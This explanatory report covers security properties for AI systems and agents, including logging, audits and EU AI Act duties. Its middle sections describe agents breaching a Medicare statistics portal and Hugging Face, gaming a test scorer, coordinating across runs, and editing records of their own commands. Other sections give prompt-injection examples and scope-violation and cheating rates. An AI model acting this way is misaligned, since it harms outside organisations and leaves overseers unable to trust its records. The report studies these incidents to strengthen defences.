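More access helped in some games but not in others. For the AI agents that tried the 2025 puzzle, success depended mainly on tools for reading the model's internal calculations and searching its training data. On AuditBench, which had no training-data search, the best tools used another model to write many varied prompts. One tool that changed the model's internal calculations to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they did not have.

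Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent may not use a good tool. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered a tool for continuing raw text, the agent never tried it. Average success across tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the target, ranging from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor, and a stronger model might do better. But allowing ten guesses per attempt is generous, and an auditor of a real product would not know whether there was anything to find.

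### The Medicare breach

As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. On 18 June 2026 US time (early on 19 June in Australia), it then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

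Information Age's account, based on emails and messages released to the Australian parliament, allows each delay to be measured. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date Services Australia alerted Australia's signals intelligence agency.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
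| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia alerts the signals intelligence agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI could reconstruct much of what had happened from its records. The company could tell Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The model had then read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company also said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or kept its access.

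That last statement is only as reliable as the records behind it, because an incomplete log would also contain no evidence. Services Australia needed its own records to check the claim, but its systems had not detected the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI discovered the incident late because nobody had looked for it earlier. It found the incident during a retrospective search for misbehaviour across billions of agent runs, a month after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. People cannot read billions of runs, but software could flag some patterns the same day, such as an agent opening non-public files elsewhere after a website has refused it.

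Notification was a separate failure. OpenAI took about another month to tell Services Australia, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Better logs might have shortened that work, but OpenAI would still have written to a public inbox instead of calling a senior official, and the agency would still have taken as long to read the message. A team should measure time to discovery and time to notification separately.

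The breach was a failure of confidentiality for Services Australia, so the triad covers the harm itself. It does not cover how long the agency remained unaware of the breach, or who was then accountable for it. OpenAI accepted that its models had taken actions it "did not intend". Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence. Tracing the action to OpenAI did not settle what holding it accountable would involve.

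Anthropic was similarly slow to notice breaches during its own tests. In July 2026, it found that they dated back to April, so the earliest had gone unnoticed for two to four months. Some record must have survived for the company to date the breaches, but as with OpenAI, nobody had learned from it in time.

### What detailed logs cost

Like a chatbot's stored conversations, an agent's logs are a target for thieves. The payment agent's journal would contain bank details, invoices, emails and staff names in one place, so a thief might be able to steal them all from it without breaking into the separate systems.

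*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides the information an auditor may need into structural, procedural, operational and technical categories. Giving auditors full access also exposes more sensitive material, but withholding the most sensitive material prevents them from giving any assurance about the model itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors see such material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise what is too sensitive to share. They would publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. However, AI summaries can omit important evidence, as when Anthropic's auditing agent left out the evidence against two of its three saboteurs.

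Privacy can also conflict with a hash chain, because removing a customer's emails from the log at their request would break the chain. The firm can avoid this by storing the emails separately and putting only their hashes in the log. It can then delete an email without breaking the chain. It should add a secret random value to each email before hashing it, and delete that value along with the email. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short message and check the guess against the remaining hash.

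Deleting detailed logs quickly leaves less for a thief to steal, but also less evidence for a later review. If OpenAI had deleted its detailed logs after 30 days, its August review would have come too late to find the June breach. A team should therefore base its retention period on how long it takes to discover incidents, and shorten the period only as it detects them faster.

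## 2025 to 2026: properties proposed for AI agents

Even a perfect log shows only what an agent did. The company still has to say whether it wanted the agent to do it, which is harder than with ordinary software. When a company gives an accounting program access to its bank account, it approves code that somebody wrote in advance. An AI agent works out its own steps from an instruction in ordinary language, so the company can choose which accounts and tools the agent may use but can't list beforehand everything the agent will do with them.

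An agent may take a permitted action when nobody wants it to. It can also cause harm without an outside attacker if it pursues its operator's goal in a harmful way. Between August 2025 and September 2026, researchers proposed several properties to address these problems.

### Trust and human autonomy

*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) adds trust and autonomy to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Trust means justified confidence in what an AI system presents as knowledge, even when someone is trying to manipulate the system. Autonomy means that people keep their independent judgement when an AI system helps them make decisions. This report calls the second property human autonomy, because an agent's autonomy is its freedom to act without people.

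Aydin was concerned with attacks that arrive through normal channels. Suppose an investment firm uses an AI system to analyse market news, and an attacker feeds it slightly biased information over many exchanges. The system's advice gradually comes to suit the attacker, even though nobody has broken in and the system runs normally.

To compare such attacks, Aydin proposed a risk score with two steps:

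inherent risk = norm(E × I × κ)

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − M)

E is the share of attacks that succeed, and I is their impact. κ is the variation in success rates between models, which Aydin calculated as the 75th percentile divided by the median. M is the fraction by which a defence reduces the success rate, and is negative if the defence increases it. The function "norm" rescales the results so that the lowest-scoring of seven attack types gets 0 and the highest gets 10.

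One attack type plants false claims in the material a model is working from. It succeeded 55.9% of the time in the median model. Aydin multiplied that rate by a κ of 1.132 and an impact of 1, the value used for every attack, to get a raw score of 0.633. The seven raw scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.999, so the inherent risk was 10 × (0.633 − 0.234)/(0.999 − 0.234), or about 5.2. The defence backfired in the median case, with an M of −0.32, and raised the residual risk to about 6.9.

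The rescaling has a serious flaw. Attacks that persuade a model to adopt a less restricted role succeeded 21.7% of the time, but their inherent risk is zero because they had the lowest raw score. Their residual risk is therefore also zero, even if a defence doubles their success rate. If Aydin had tested an eighth attack that always failed, the role attacks' score would have risen from 0 to 2.3 without any change in the attacks themselves. A team would learn more from the original success rates and its own estimate of the impact.

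The scores come from 12,180 trials on seven models, which Aydin tested under normal conditions, under attack, and under attack with a defence. Aydin reports that identical defences had effects ranging from a 96% reduction in vulnerability to a 135% increase, but the two ends of that range come from different types of attack. Against planted claims alone, the effect of prompting the model to verify its information ranged from none to a 135% increase in errors. This is still good evidence that a team should test a defence on the model it will use.

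The trials partially support trust as a property. In one test, 93.1% of the identifiers that the median model under attack gave for academic papers were invalid, so a reader would have little reason to trust its references. But no trial measured whether people kept their own judgement. Aydin's evidence for human autonomy comes from a separate study of 151 people, in which a three-minute lesson on thinking first and verifying AI output improved security decisions by 7.87 percentage points. This suggests that brief training helps people, but it doesn't give teams a measure of human autonomy that they could require of an AI system.

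### Permissions that outlast trust

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, December 2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes a "trust-authorisation mismatch". An agent's permissions usually stay fixed while its trustworthiness changes with what it reads. For example, an agent with permission to read email may summarise meeting notes, but after reading a hostile message it may use the same permission to collect password-reset links.

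Shi and colleagues divide an agent's work into beliefs (what it takes to be true), intentions (its plan) and permissions (what the host system lets it do). They propose that the host system should check each action with a ratio:

(trust in the beliefs × trust in the intention) / risk of the action

If the ratio is high, the agent may proceed. If it is in a middle range, the system asks a person, and if it is low, the system refuses.

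Suppose a firm gives the plan to pay an invoice a trust score of 0.9 and the payment a risk score of 0.5. The system multiplies the plan's trust score by the invoice's trust score, then divides by the risk score. It allows the payment if the result is above 1.5, refuses it if the result is below 1, and otherwise asks a manager to decide. An invoice from an approved supplier's website, with a trust score of 0.9, gives 1.62, so the system would allow the payment. An invoice emailed by a stranger, with a score of 0.4, gives 0.72, so the system would refuse it. An invoice with a score of 0.7 gives 1.26 and would go to the manager. A skilfully forged invoice might also score 0.9 and be paid. These numbers are invented, and a real firm would find it difficult to choose its own.

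Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will violate its permissions. Someone could instruct an agent to delete a computer's files only if a certain other program finishes running, and no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will finish. A firm often doesn't need such a prediction. For example, its bank can refuse any transfer above £5,000 when the agent attempts it. But the bank cannot tell whether the firm wanted a particular £4,000 transfer, so checking each action when the agent attempts it works better for limits on amounts than for limits on purposes.

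### Integrity of goals and permissions

The most detailed list came in September 2026. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies, kept the triad and added six properties. Two of them require the agent's memory and knowledge to be free from tampering and the agent to treat each instruction according to who sent it. The other four are more relevant to what an agent may do:

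- Goal integrity: the agent pursues its authorised objective, within its constraints, and no adversary has redirected it.
- Authorisation integrity: the agent's actions stay within the authority that people have delegated to it, even when it combines several tools or passes work to another agent.
- Oversight: supervisors can see important actions and who is responsible for them, and have the information and authority to stop the agent. Baek and colleagues pair this with accountability.
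- Physical safety: an agent that controls machinery does not cause injury, damage or dangerous conditions.

Authorisation integrity covers combinations of steps, because steps that are each permitted can add up to something forbidden. For example, a payment agent that may spend up to £5,000 per invoice could pay a £9,000 invoice in two transfers of £4,500. Each transfer would pass the bank's check, but together they would exceed the agent's authority.

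To find out how much researchers had tested, Baek and colleagues examined 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or other materials. Sixteen tested single agents, and few dealt with human oversight or attacks that persist from one session to the next. Baek and colleagues warn that these findings describe the studies they selected, not the whole field.

The studies also defined a successful attack differently. One measured whether the attacker achieved a goal in a simulated environment, another whether agents changed their answers on a multiple-choice test, and a third whether invented personal details leaked. Agents arranged in a chain were especially vulnerable when an attacker altered their messages, but they leaked less personal information than most other arrangements. A team therefore can't rank designs by a single attack success rate.

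| Proposed property | Definition | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (Aydin) | People have good reason to believe what the system presents as knowledge | False claims or invalid references under attack | Trials on seven models |
| Human autonomy (Aydin) | People keep their own judgement | None for an AI system | A lesson improved decisions among 151 people |
| Match between trust and permissions (Shi and colleagues) | Permissions keep pace with the agent's current trustworthiness | Ratio of trust to risk | A survey of attacks and defences, and a proof about prediction |
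| Goal integrity (Baek and colleagues) | No adversary has redirected the agent | Attack success rate | Many experiments, mostly on single agents |
| Authorisation integrity (Baek and colleagues) | Actions stay within delegated authority | Share of test runs with an out-of-scope action | Experiments, and breaches in 2026 |
| Oversight (Baek and colleagues) | Supervisors can see, attribute and stop important actions | No common measure | Few of the 22 studies |
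| Physical safety (Baek and colleagues) | No injury, damage or dangerous conditions | Harmful or dangerous events in tests | Baek and colleagues call for more research |

### Which proposals are new

The table applies the separate-failure test to six imagined attacks.

| Property and case | Integrity means unaltered data | Integrity includes system integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: a stranger publishes a false profit figure, and a research assistant repeats it as fact | Separate failure | Failure of integrity |
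| Human autonomy: a shop sets up its own sales assistant to wear customers down until they buy | Separate failure | Separate failure |
| Goal integrity: text in an invoice makes the agent pay a fraudster | Separate failure | Failure of integrity |
| Authorisation integrity: a supplier persuades the agent to split a £9,000 invoice to avoid the £5,000 limit | Separate failure | Failure of integrity |
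| Oversight: a fraudster submits so many harmless invoices that the manager stops reading them before approving payments | Separate failure | Failure of integrity if the firm specified a proper review |
| Physical safety: an employee gives a warehouse robot a permitted order, knowing that it will hit a colleague | Separate failure | Failure of integrity if the firm specified that the robot must avoid people |

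Goal integrity and authorisation integrity are narrower kinds of system integrity, but they are worth separating because they call for different controls. An agent that pays a fraudster £4,000 has stayed within its spending limit but is serving the wrong goal, and a lower limit would only reduce the loss. If an agent splits a genuine £9,000 invoice into payments below the limit, it is serving the right goal but has exceeded its authority, which the bank could prevent by applying the limit to each invoice's total.

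Aydin's definition of trust is also mostly about integrity. Aydin separately redefines integrity as accurate reasoning under attack, so a system that adopts a planted falsehood violates both properties.

The mismatch that Shi and colleagues describe is not in the table because it is a weakness and not yet a failure. An agent that has read a hostile message and still has access to email may do nothing wrong. If it then collects password-reset links, it breaks goal or authorisation integrity. Adjusting permissions as trust changes is therefore best understood as a control that supports those properties.

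Oversight overlaps heavily with auditability and accountability but adds the power to intervene. A firm could log every action an agent takes and name a person responsible for each one, and still have no quick way to stop the agent.

Of the proposed properties, human autonomy has the strongest case for being new. In the shop example, the assistant does what its owner intends, and the customers are the ones who need protection. The triad does not cover this because it usually describes security from the owner's side. For the same reason, it does not cover a customer hiding an illegal service on a rented cloud server. However, a team cannot yet test whether human autonomy holds, because there is no agreed measure of it.

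Physical safety matters to any firm with robots, but safety engineers already have reason to deal with it because most robot accidents involve no attacker. A security team can cover the accidents that somebody causes deliberately.

Mostafavi's survey defines security by confidentiality, integrity and availability alone, and treats it as one of six dimensions of trustworthiness, alongside safety, privacy, explainability, fairness and accountability. This works well enough for fairness, which has its own specialists, but less well for authorisation, because the team that protects a firm's systems also has to decide what an agent may access.

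### The breach of Hugging Face

An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions and targets that its operator has permitted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went far outside their authorised scope during a test. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents on computers that it believed it had isolated from the internet.

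According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained access to some internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the breach the next day. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

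OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

No outsider had told the agents to carry out the attack. METR concluded that its main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it into passing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The scorer did not run the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

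Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside the scope of their task. A few refused to take part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to. The second agent had no authority to approve anything, so its message should have made no difference.

Some agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, at least one entry showed a different command from the one the agent had run. METR describes these changes as small in scale.

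METR's figures are estimates. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted.

For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary breach of the triad, since intruders saw private data and ran their own code on its servers. For OpenAI, authorisation integrity clearly failed, because the agents attacked a company that nobody had authorised them to attack. Whether goal integrity failed is less clear. Baek and colleagues define it as the absence of adversarial redirection, and no outside adversary had redirected the agents. But Baek and colleagues also list reward hacking as a threat to goal integrity, and by that standard the breach counts as a failure.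 Their definition is therefore narrower than their list of threats.

### Testing whether agents stay in scope

A natural measure of authorised scope is the share of test runs in which an agent does something its operator has not permitted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated this after a security incident of its own. It found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in at least nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

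These rates depend on how clearly the institute defined the scope. The agents' instructions listed the simulated networks they could attack and some systems they could not, but OpenAI reports that the institute gave the agents live internet access without telling them how they could use it. Some of the failures may therefore reflect incomplete instructions as well as the models' behaviour. A firm has to define the scope in writing before it can measure whether agents stay within it.

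It also has to separate scope violations from other kinds of misconduct. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Those figures combine prohibited actions with shortcuts and workarounds, so they do not measure how often a model went outside its scope.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much results can vary between tests. UK AISI ran simulations to see whether the model would carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software the target depends on. Astra carried out these attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

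OpenAI's system card, by contrast, describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the software security company Socket quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket points out that the launch announcement omitted independent findings that were less favourable to Astra, though the system card included some of them.

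Both sets of results could be correct. An agent may respect a clearly named target in one test but attack something else in another, where the attack would help it finish the job. A newer model may also complete attacks that an older one would attempt but fail at. A company choosing between the two models should therefore test them on tasks and permissions like its own rather than rely on either ranking.

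An agent that acts outside its scope can also delay its developer's work. After the July breach, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

### Security, safety or both

Whether authorised scope is a security property depends largely on whether the agent itself can count as the attacker.

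The case for calling it a security property is that an agent can behave like an intruder, whatever the reason. OpenAI's agents looked for weaknesses, used stolen credentials and altered records, and Hugging Face needed the same protection against them as it would against criminals. Security teams already plan for employees who misuse their access. *Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Metin, Karaca and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating incidents involving agents like automated insider threats, and giving an agent only the tools and permissions it needs. These limits also help when an outside attacker pushes an agent out of scope.

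Worst-case planning matters more when there are many agents. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its isolated computer, the chance that at least one gets out is about 70%. Once one does, it can tell the others, as happened in July.

The argument for calling it a safety property rests on the cause of the breach. Nobody wanted to harm Hugging Face, and OpenAI traced the breach partly to training that had rewarded cheating and to tasks that agents could not solve and rarely gave up on. Stronger security barriers would not correct either problem. Developers can make such behaviour rarer by rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible. In later tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software.

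Baek and colleagues limit the scope of security in a similar way. They include deceptive or misaligned behaviour only if someone has induced or planted it, or if it can be exploited as a security failure. Without a limit like this, a security team could become responsible for every mistake an agent makes. For example, an agent that tidies the wrong folder because its instructions were vague has acted outside its scope, but handling the mistake as an intrusion would not improve the instructions.

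Authorised scope is both a security and a safety property, and neither kind of work is enough alone. In the hypothetical case, if better training cut each agent's chance of escaping from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents escaped would fall from 70% to about 1%. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. With 50,000 agents at the lower rate, the chance would be 39%, and the company would again depend on its monitoring and on the limits to what an escaped agent could reach.

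## When to adopt an added property

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, imposes some duties that correspond closely to added properties such as detectability. A company must meet the duties that apply to it, even if it otherwise considers only confidentiality, integrity and availability. Where no duty applies, it needs another basis for deciding whether to adopt a property.

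### Duties in European law

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, changed the timetable. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published the law on 24 July and it was to take effect three days later. The table shows the duties that matter most for added properties.

| Duty in the AI Act | Systems covered | Related property | Applies from |
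|---|---|---|---|
| Find and correct harmful biases (Article 10) | High-risk | Fairness | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Record events automatically (Article 12) | High-risk | Auditability and accountability | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Be accurate, robust and secure (Article 15) | High-risk | Robustness, and the triad | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Mark generated content (Article 50) | Generators of audio, images, video or text | Detectability | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
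| Guard against sexual images of children or of people who have not consented (Article 5) | Systems that could foreseeably produce them | Robustness of guardrails | 2 December 2026 |

Three of the duties have two start dates because a system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including judging whether a person is creditworthy, and the duties for these start in December 2027. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices. The duties for AI that serves as a safety component in one of those products start in August 2028.

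The imagined bank's loan-scoring model therefore falls under the earlier date. How much the bank has to do depends on its role. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, the bank is a "provider" if it builds the model and puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer" if it uses someone else's model. Articles 12 and 15 apply mainly to providers.

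There is also a large exemption for older systems. If a high-risk system is in use before the start date for its duties, those duties apply only once somebody significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that starts using its model in November 2027 could run it for years without the required logs. This would save the bank some money, but it would be unable to investigate if someone poisoned its training data.

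### What the duties require

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result.

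For other systems, the provider has to work out what to record, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* has some suggestions for engineers. A log of the model's inputs and outputs serves all three purposes. To trace a fault to its origin, a team also needs to record which version of the training data it used and how it produced each model. If an employee had biased the loan model by selecting genuine files, the log of individual decisions would show the bias, but the bank would need the training data records to find where it came from.

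Article 12 does not require the logs to resist tampering, but the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 may, since a system is hard to describe as secure if an intruder can rewrite its logs.

Article 15 does not specify the required level of protection. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, part of a training course on AI and data protection, summarises the duty as a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the system's purpose. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists yes-or-no items as evidence of compliance, such as whether the provider has documented error rates and completed robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A provider could answer yes to both even if the system performed badly in the tests. Testing under difficult conditions is also different from testing against an attacker, so the robustness report may need a separate section on inputs chosen by an attacker.

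Article 50 already applies in full. According to the European Commission, the marks must be machine-readable, effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. AI News reports that the duty applies only "as far as this is technically feasible" and does not cover minor editing help, such as a routine photo touch-up. Because of the feasibility limit, a developer can comply even if a determined forger can remove the mark, provided that better marking was not feasible.

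The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not those that fall under Article 50. Developers of open image generators therefore have the same marking duty as large companies, although few open models marked their pictures in 2025. Anyone who breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*).

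Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, which Hamit says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a law firm article, says that signatories can rely on the code's measures to show compliance, while others have to show that their own measures are good enough. But the European Parliament and Council say such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, so a regulator need not assume that a signatory complies. Signing probably makes compliance easier to argue, but testing the watermark is still sensible.

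The new ban in Article 5 is partly a robustness requirement, though it does not use the term. It applies to generators intended to make the prohibited images. It also applies if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law, say that safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". This is close to a threat model that includes a user who rewords a prompt, but probably not an expert who retrains an open model to remove its guardrails.

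According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, AI agents that deal with people must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, both at each new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation. If the imagined payment agent emailed a supplier about an invoice, it would have to identify itself as an AI system and name the firm. The disclosure would help the supplier hold someone accountable, but it would not tell the firm which of its managers approved the payment.

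The amendments also strengthen auditability where a system's owner may be hiding something. The EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to give access to such a system, explain it and keep relevant records, and can appoint outside auditors to help. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection. A power to compel an audit is more useful against an owner with something to hide than a property the owner can choose not to adopt, but the office can use it only if it has some reason to investigate.

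Rules on marking differ outside Europe. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and California passed a marking law for large generators in 2024. A company that sells in either place has to check those rules separately.

### Standards are late

A duty to be "robust" or "secure" is hard to meet without an agreed test. In European product law, harmonised standards usually supply one. These are technical standards that the EU formally recognises, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law they cover.

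The European Parliament and Council cite late standards for high-risk AI and the slow appointment of national authorities among the main reasons for postponing the duties from August 2026. The Commission must explain by 1 August 2027 how the Act fits with product laws. It must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties of credit-scoring providers begin.

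Some companies can use security work they already do. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital components. A high-risk AI system that meets them counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers it. This does not extend to the article's accuracy and robustness parts. In 2025, ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI that a team can use as a starting point.

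Even a finished standard is unlikely to set every threshold. It can require a bank to compare error rates across groups, but the acceptable gap depends on the loans, the size of each group and the harm a refusal causes. A team that waits for an official number may wait indefinitely, with nothing to compare its test results against.

### What practitioners do

There is little evidence about how teams choose security properties in practice. The most relevant recent study, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), covers the broader question of how organisations decide to trust AI in software. It is based on interviews in March and April 2026 with 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, banking, aviation and government.

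Their circumstances differed widely. An architect of driver-assistance systems was aiming for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. At a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, AI wrote 22% of the production code. In a national ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies for it.

Bosch and colleagues used the interviews to derive eight dimensions for describing an organisation, each with five levels. Several resemble properties proposed for AI agents, such as the scope of an agent's authority, traceability and human oversight. They say higher levels are "not inherently better". An organisation should match its safeguards to the authority it gives the AI, because too few create risk and too many create needless work.

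It is reasonable to choose added properties system by system. If a payment agent can only draft payments for a manager to send, a detailed journal of every document it reads might be excessive. The journal becomes much more valuable once the agent can send money itself.

The study cannot show that matching works, and Bosch and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis for others to test. They found the 18 participants through their own contacts and recommendations and chose them for variety, so the sample does not represent the industry. The interviews concerned software development and did not cover whether a team should add auditability to its security plan.

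No published study appears to compare teams that adopted added properties with similar teams that did not. Such a study would be difficult because teams that expect more attacks are probably more likely to adopt the properties. Those teams might also report more incidents, because attackers target them or because they keep better records. Claims that a longer list of properties prevents breaches are therefore based on how attacks work and have no outcome data to support them. Claims that a longer list wastes time also lack outcome data.

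### Six questions

The procedure below is based on the evidence and arguments in the earlier sections. It does not come from any law or standard, and nobody has tested whether teams that use it have fewer incidents.

1. Does a law or contract require the property?
2. Would someone gain by breaking it?
3. Would the team's existing review of confidentiality, integrity and availability miss the failure?
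4. Is there a measure, with a threshold that the system can fail?
5. Who is responsible for it?
6. What would it cost the other properties?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the team has to adopt the property as far as the law or contract requires. The other questions help it decide whether to go further. For example, the bank may comply with Article 12 by keeping a log and still decide to protect the log with a hash chain, because a dishonest employee would gain by editing it.

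If the team has no duty to adopt the property, it should do so only when the answers to the second, third and fourth questions are all yes. The second question, whether someone would gain from a failure, separates security from reliability and safety. If nobody would gain, another team can usually handle the failure better. "Someone" includes the system's owner and an AI agent that could finish its task by exceeding its authority.

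The third question is more practical than the separate-failure test because the answer depends on what reviewers check, not on how they define integrity. A team can answer it by taking a specific attack, such as splitting an invoice, and looking for a test in its current plan that would catch it. If there is one, the property does not need a separate heading. If there is none, the team can add the test under a new heading or under integrity, whichever its reviewers are less likely to skip.

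A property that fails only the fourth question may still be worth pursuing. For instance, a shop has no agreed way to measure whether its AI sales assistant respects human autonomy, but it can ban certain sales tactics and study how customers respond. The shop should call autonomy a goal until it has a test that the assistant could fail.

The answer to the fifth question must be the name of a person with the authority to stop the system. A committee can advise on the threshold, but one person has to be able to act if the measure crosses it outside working hours. Fairness and detectability are especially likely to lack an owner, because security staff may think of them as legal or ethical matters, while lawyers expect engineers to monitor them.

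### The cost to other properties

Adopting one property can weaken another. Cresswell examined every pairing of fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement, and in each pair found examples of one harming the other.

Measuring fairness creates a confidentiality risk even before anyone changes the model. To compare groups, the bank needs data on which group each applicant belongs to, and a thief could steal that sensitive data. The 2026 amendments allow more organisations to process such data to find and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. The bank could keep the group data apart from the loan files and restrict access to the people who calculate the metric.

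Protecting privacy can damage fairness. A common method, differentially private training, limits how much any one record can affect the model. In ordinary training, each record changes the model's weights, and records that the model handles badly change them more. The private method caps the size of each record's change, then adds random noise. Suppose the cap is 1, a typical record from group A would cause a change of 1.25, and a typical record from group B, which the model handles worse, would cause a change of 4. The cap removes a fifth of the first record's influence and three-quarters of the second's, so the model learns less from the group it already served poorly.

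Robustness can also work against privacy. Cresswell cites tests of six common defences against adversarial examples, and all six made membership inference more successful. If the bank used one of them to stop applicants from gaming its score, the defence might make past borrowers' defaults easier to discover.

Cresswell looked for harmful interactions and left out helpful ones, so the review does not show that interactions are harmful on average. In practice, after adding a control, a team should rerun the tests for the other properties against thresholds set beforehand. If one of those properties gets much worse, the team should look for a different control before giving up the new property.

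### Three systems

The next table applies the questions to the three imagined systems. It lists EU duties as of December 2026.

| System and property | Legal duty | Who would gain by breaking it | Would a basic triad review miss it? | Main cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model: fairness | From December 2027 | A rival lender that wants the refused customers | Yes, if it checks only files and overall accuracy | Sensitive data on groups | Adopt |
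| Loan model: auditability | Logs, from December 2027 | An employee who has tampered with the training data | Yes, if nobody specified what to record | More records to steal | Adopt |
| Loan model: detectability | None | Nobody | There is no failure to miss | Wasted work | Reject |
| Public generator: detectability | In force | Fraudsters who pass off pictures as photographs | Yes, because the harm is to someone else's system | Some lost customers | Adopt |
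| Public generator: robustness of guardrails | In force for the banned sexual images | Users who want forbidden pictures | Yes, if it checks only for altered files | Refusal of some legitimate requests | Adopt |
| Payment agent: authorisation integrity | None specific | A supplier who wants to avoid a manager's review | Yes, if it checks each payment separately | Delays to some genuine payments | Adopt |
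| Payment agent: accountability | The agent must say whom it acts for | An employee who wants to hide who approved a payment | Yes, if it checks only that payments are correct | More staff data in the logs | Adopt |

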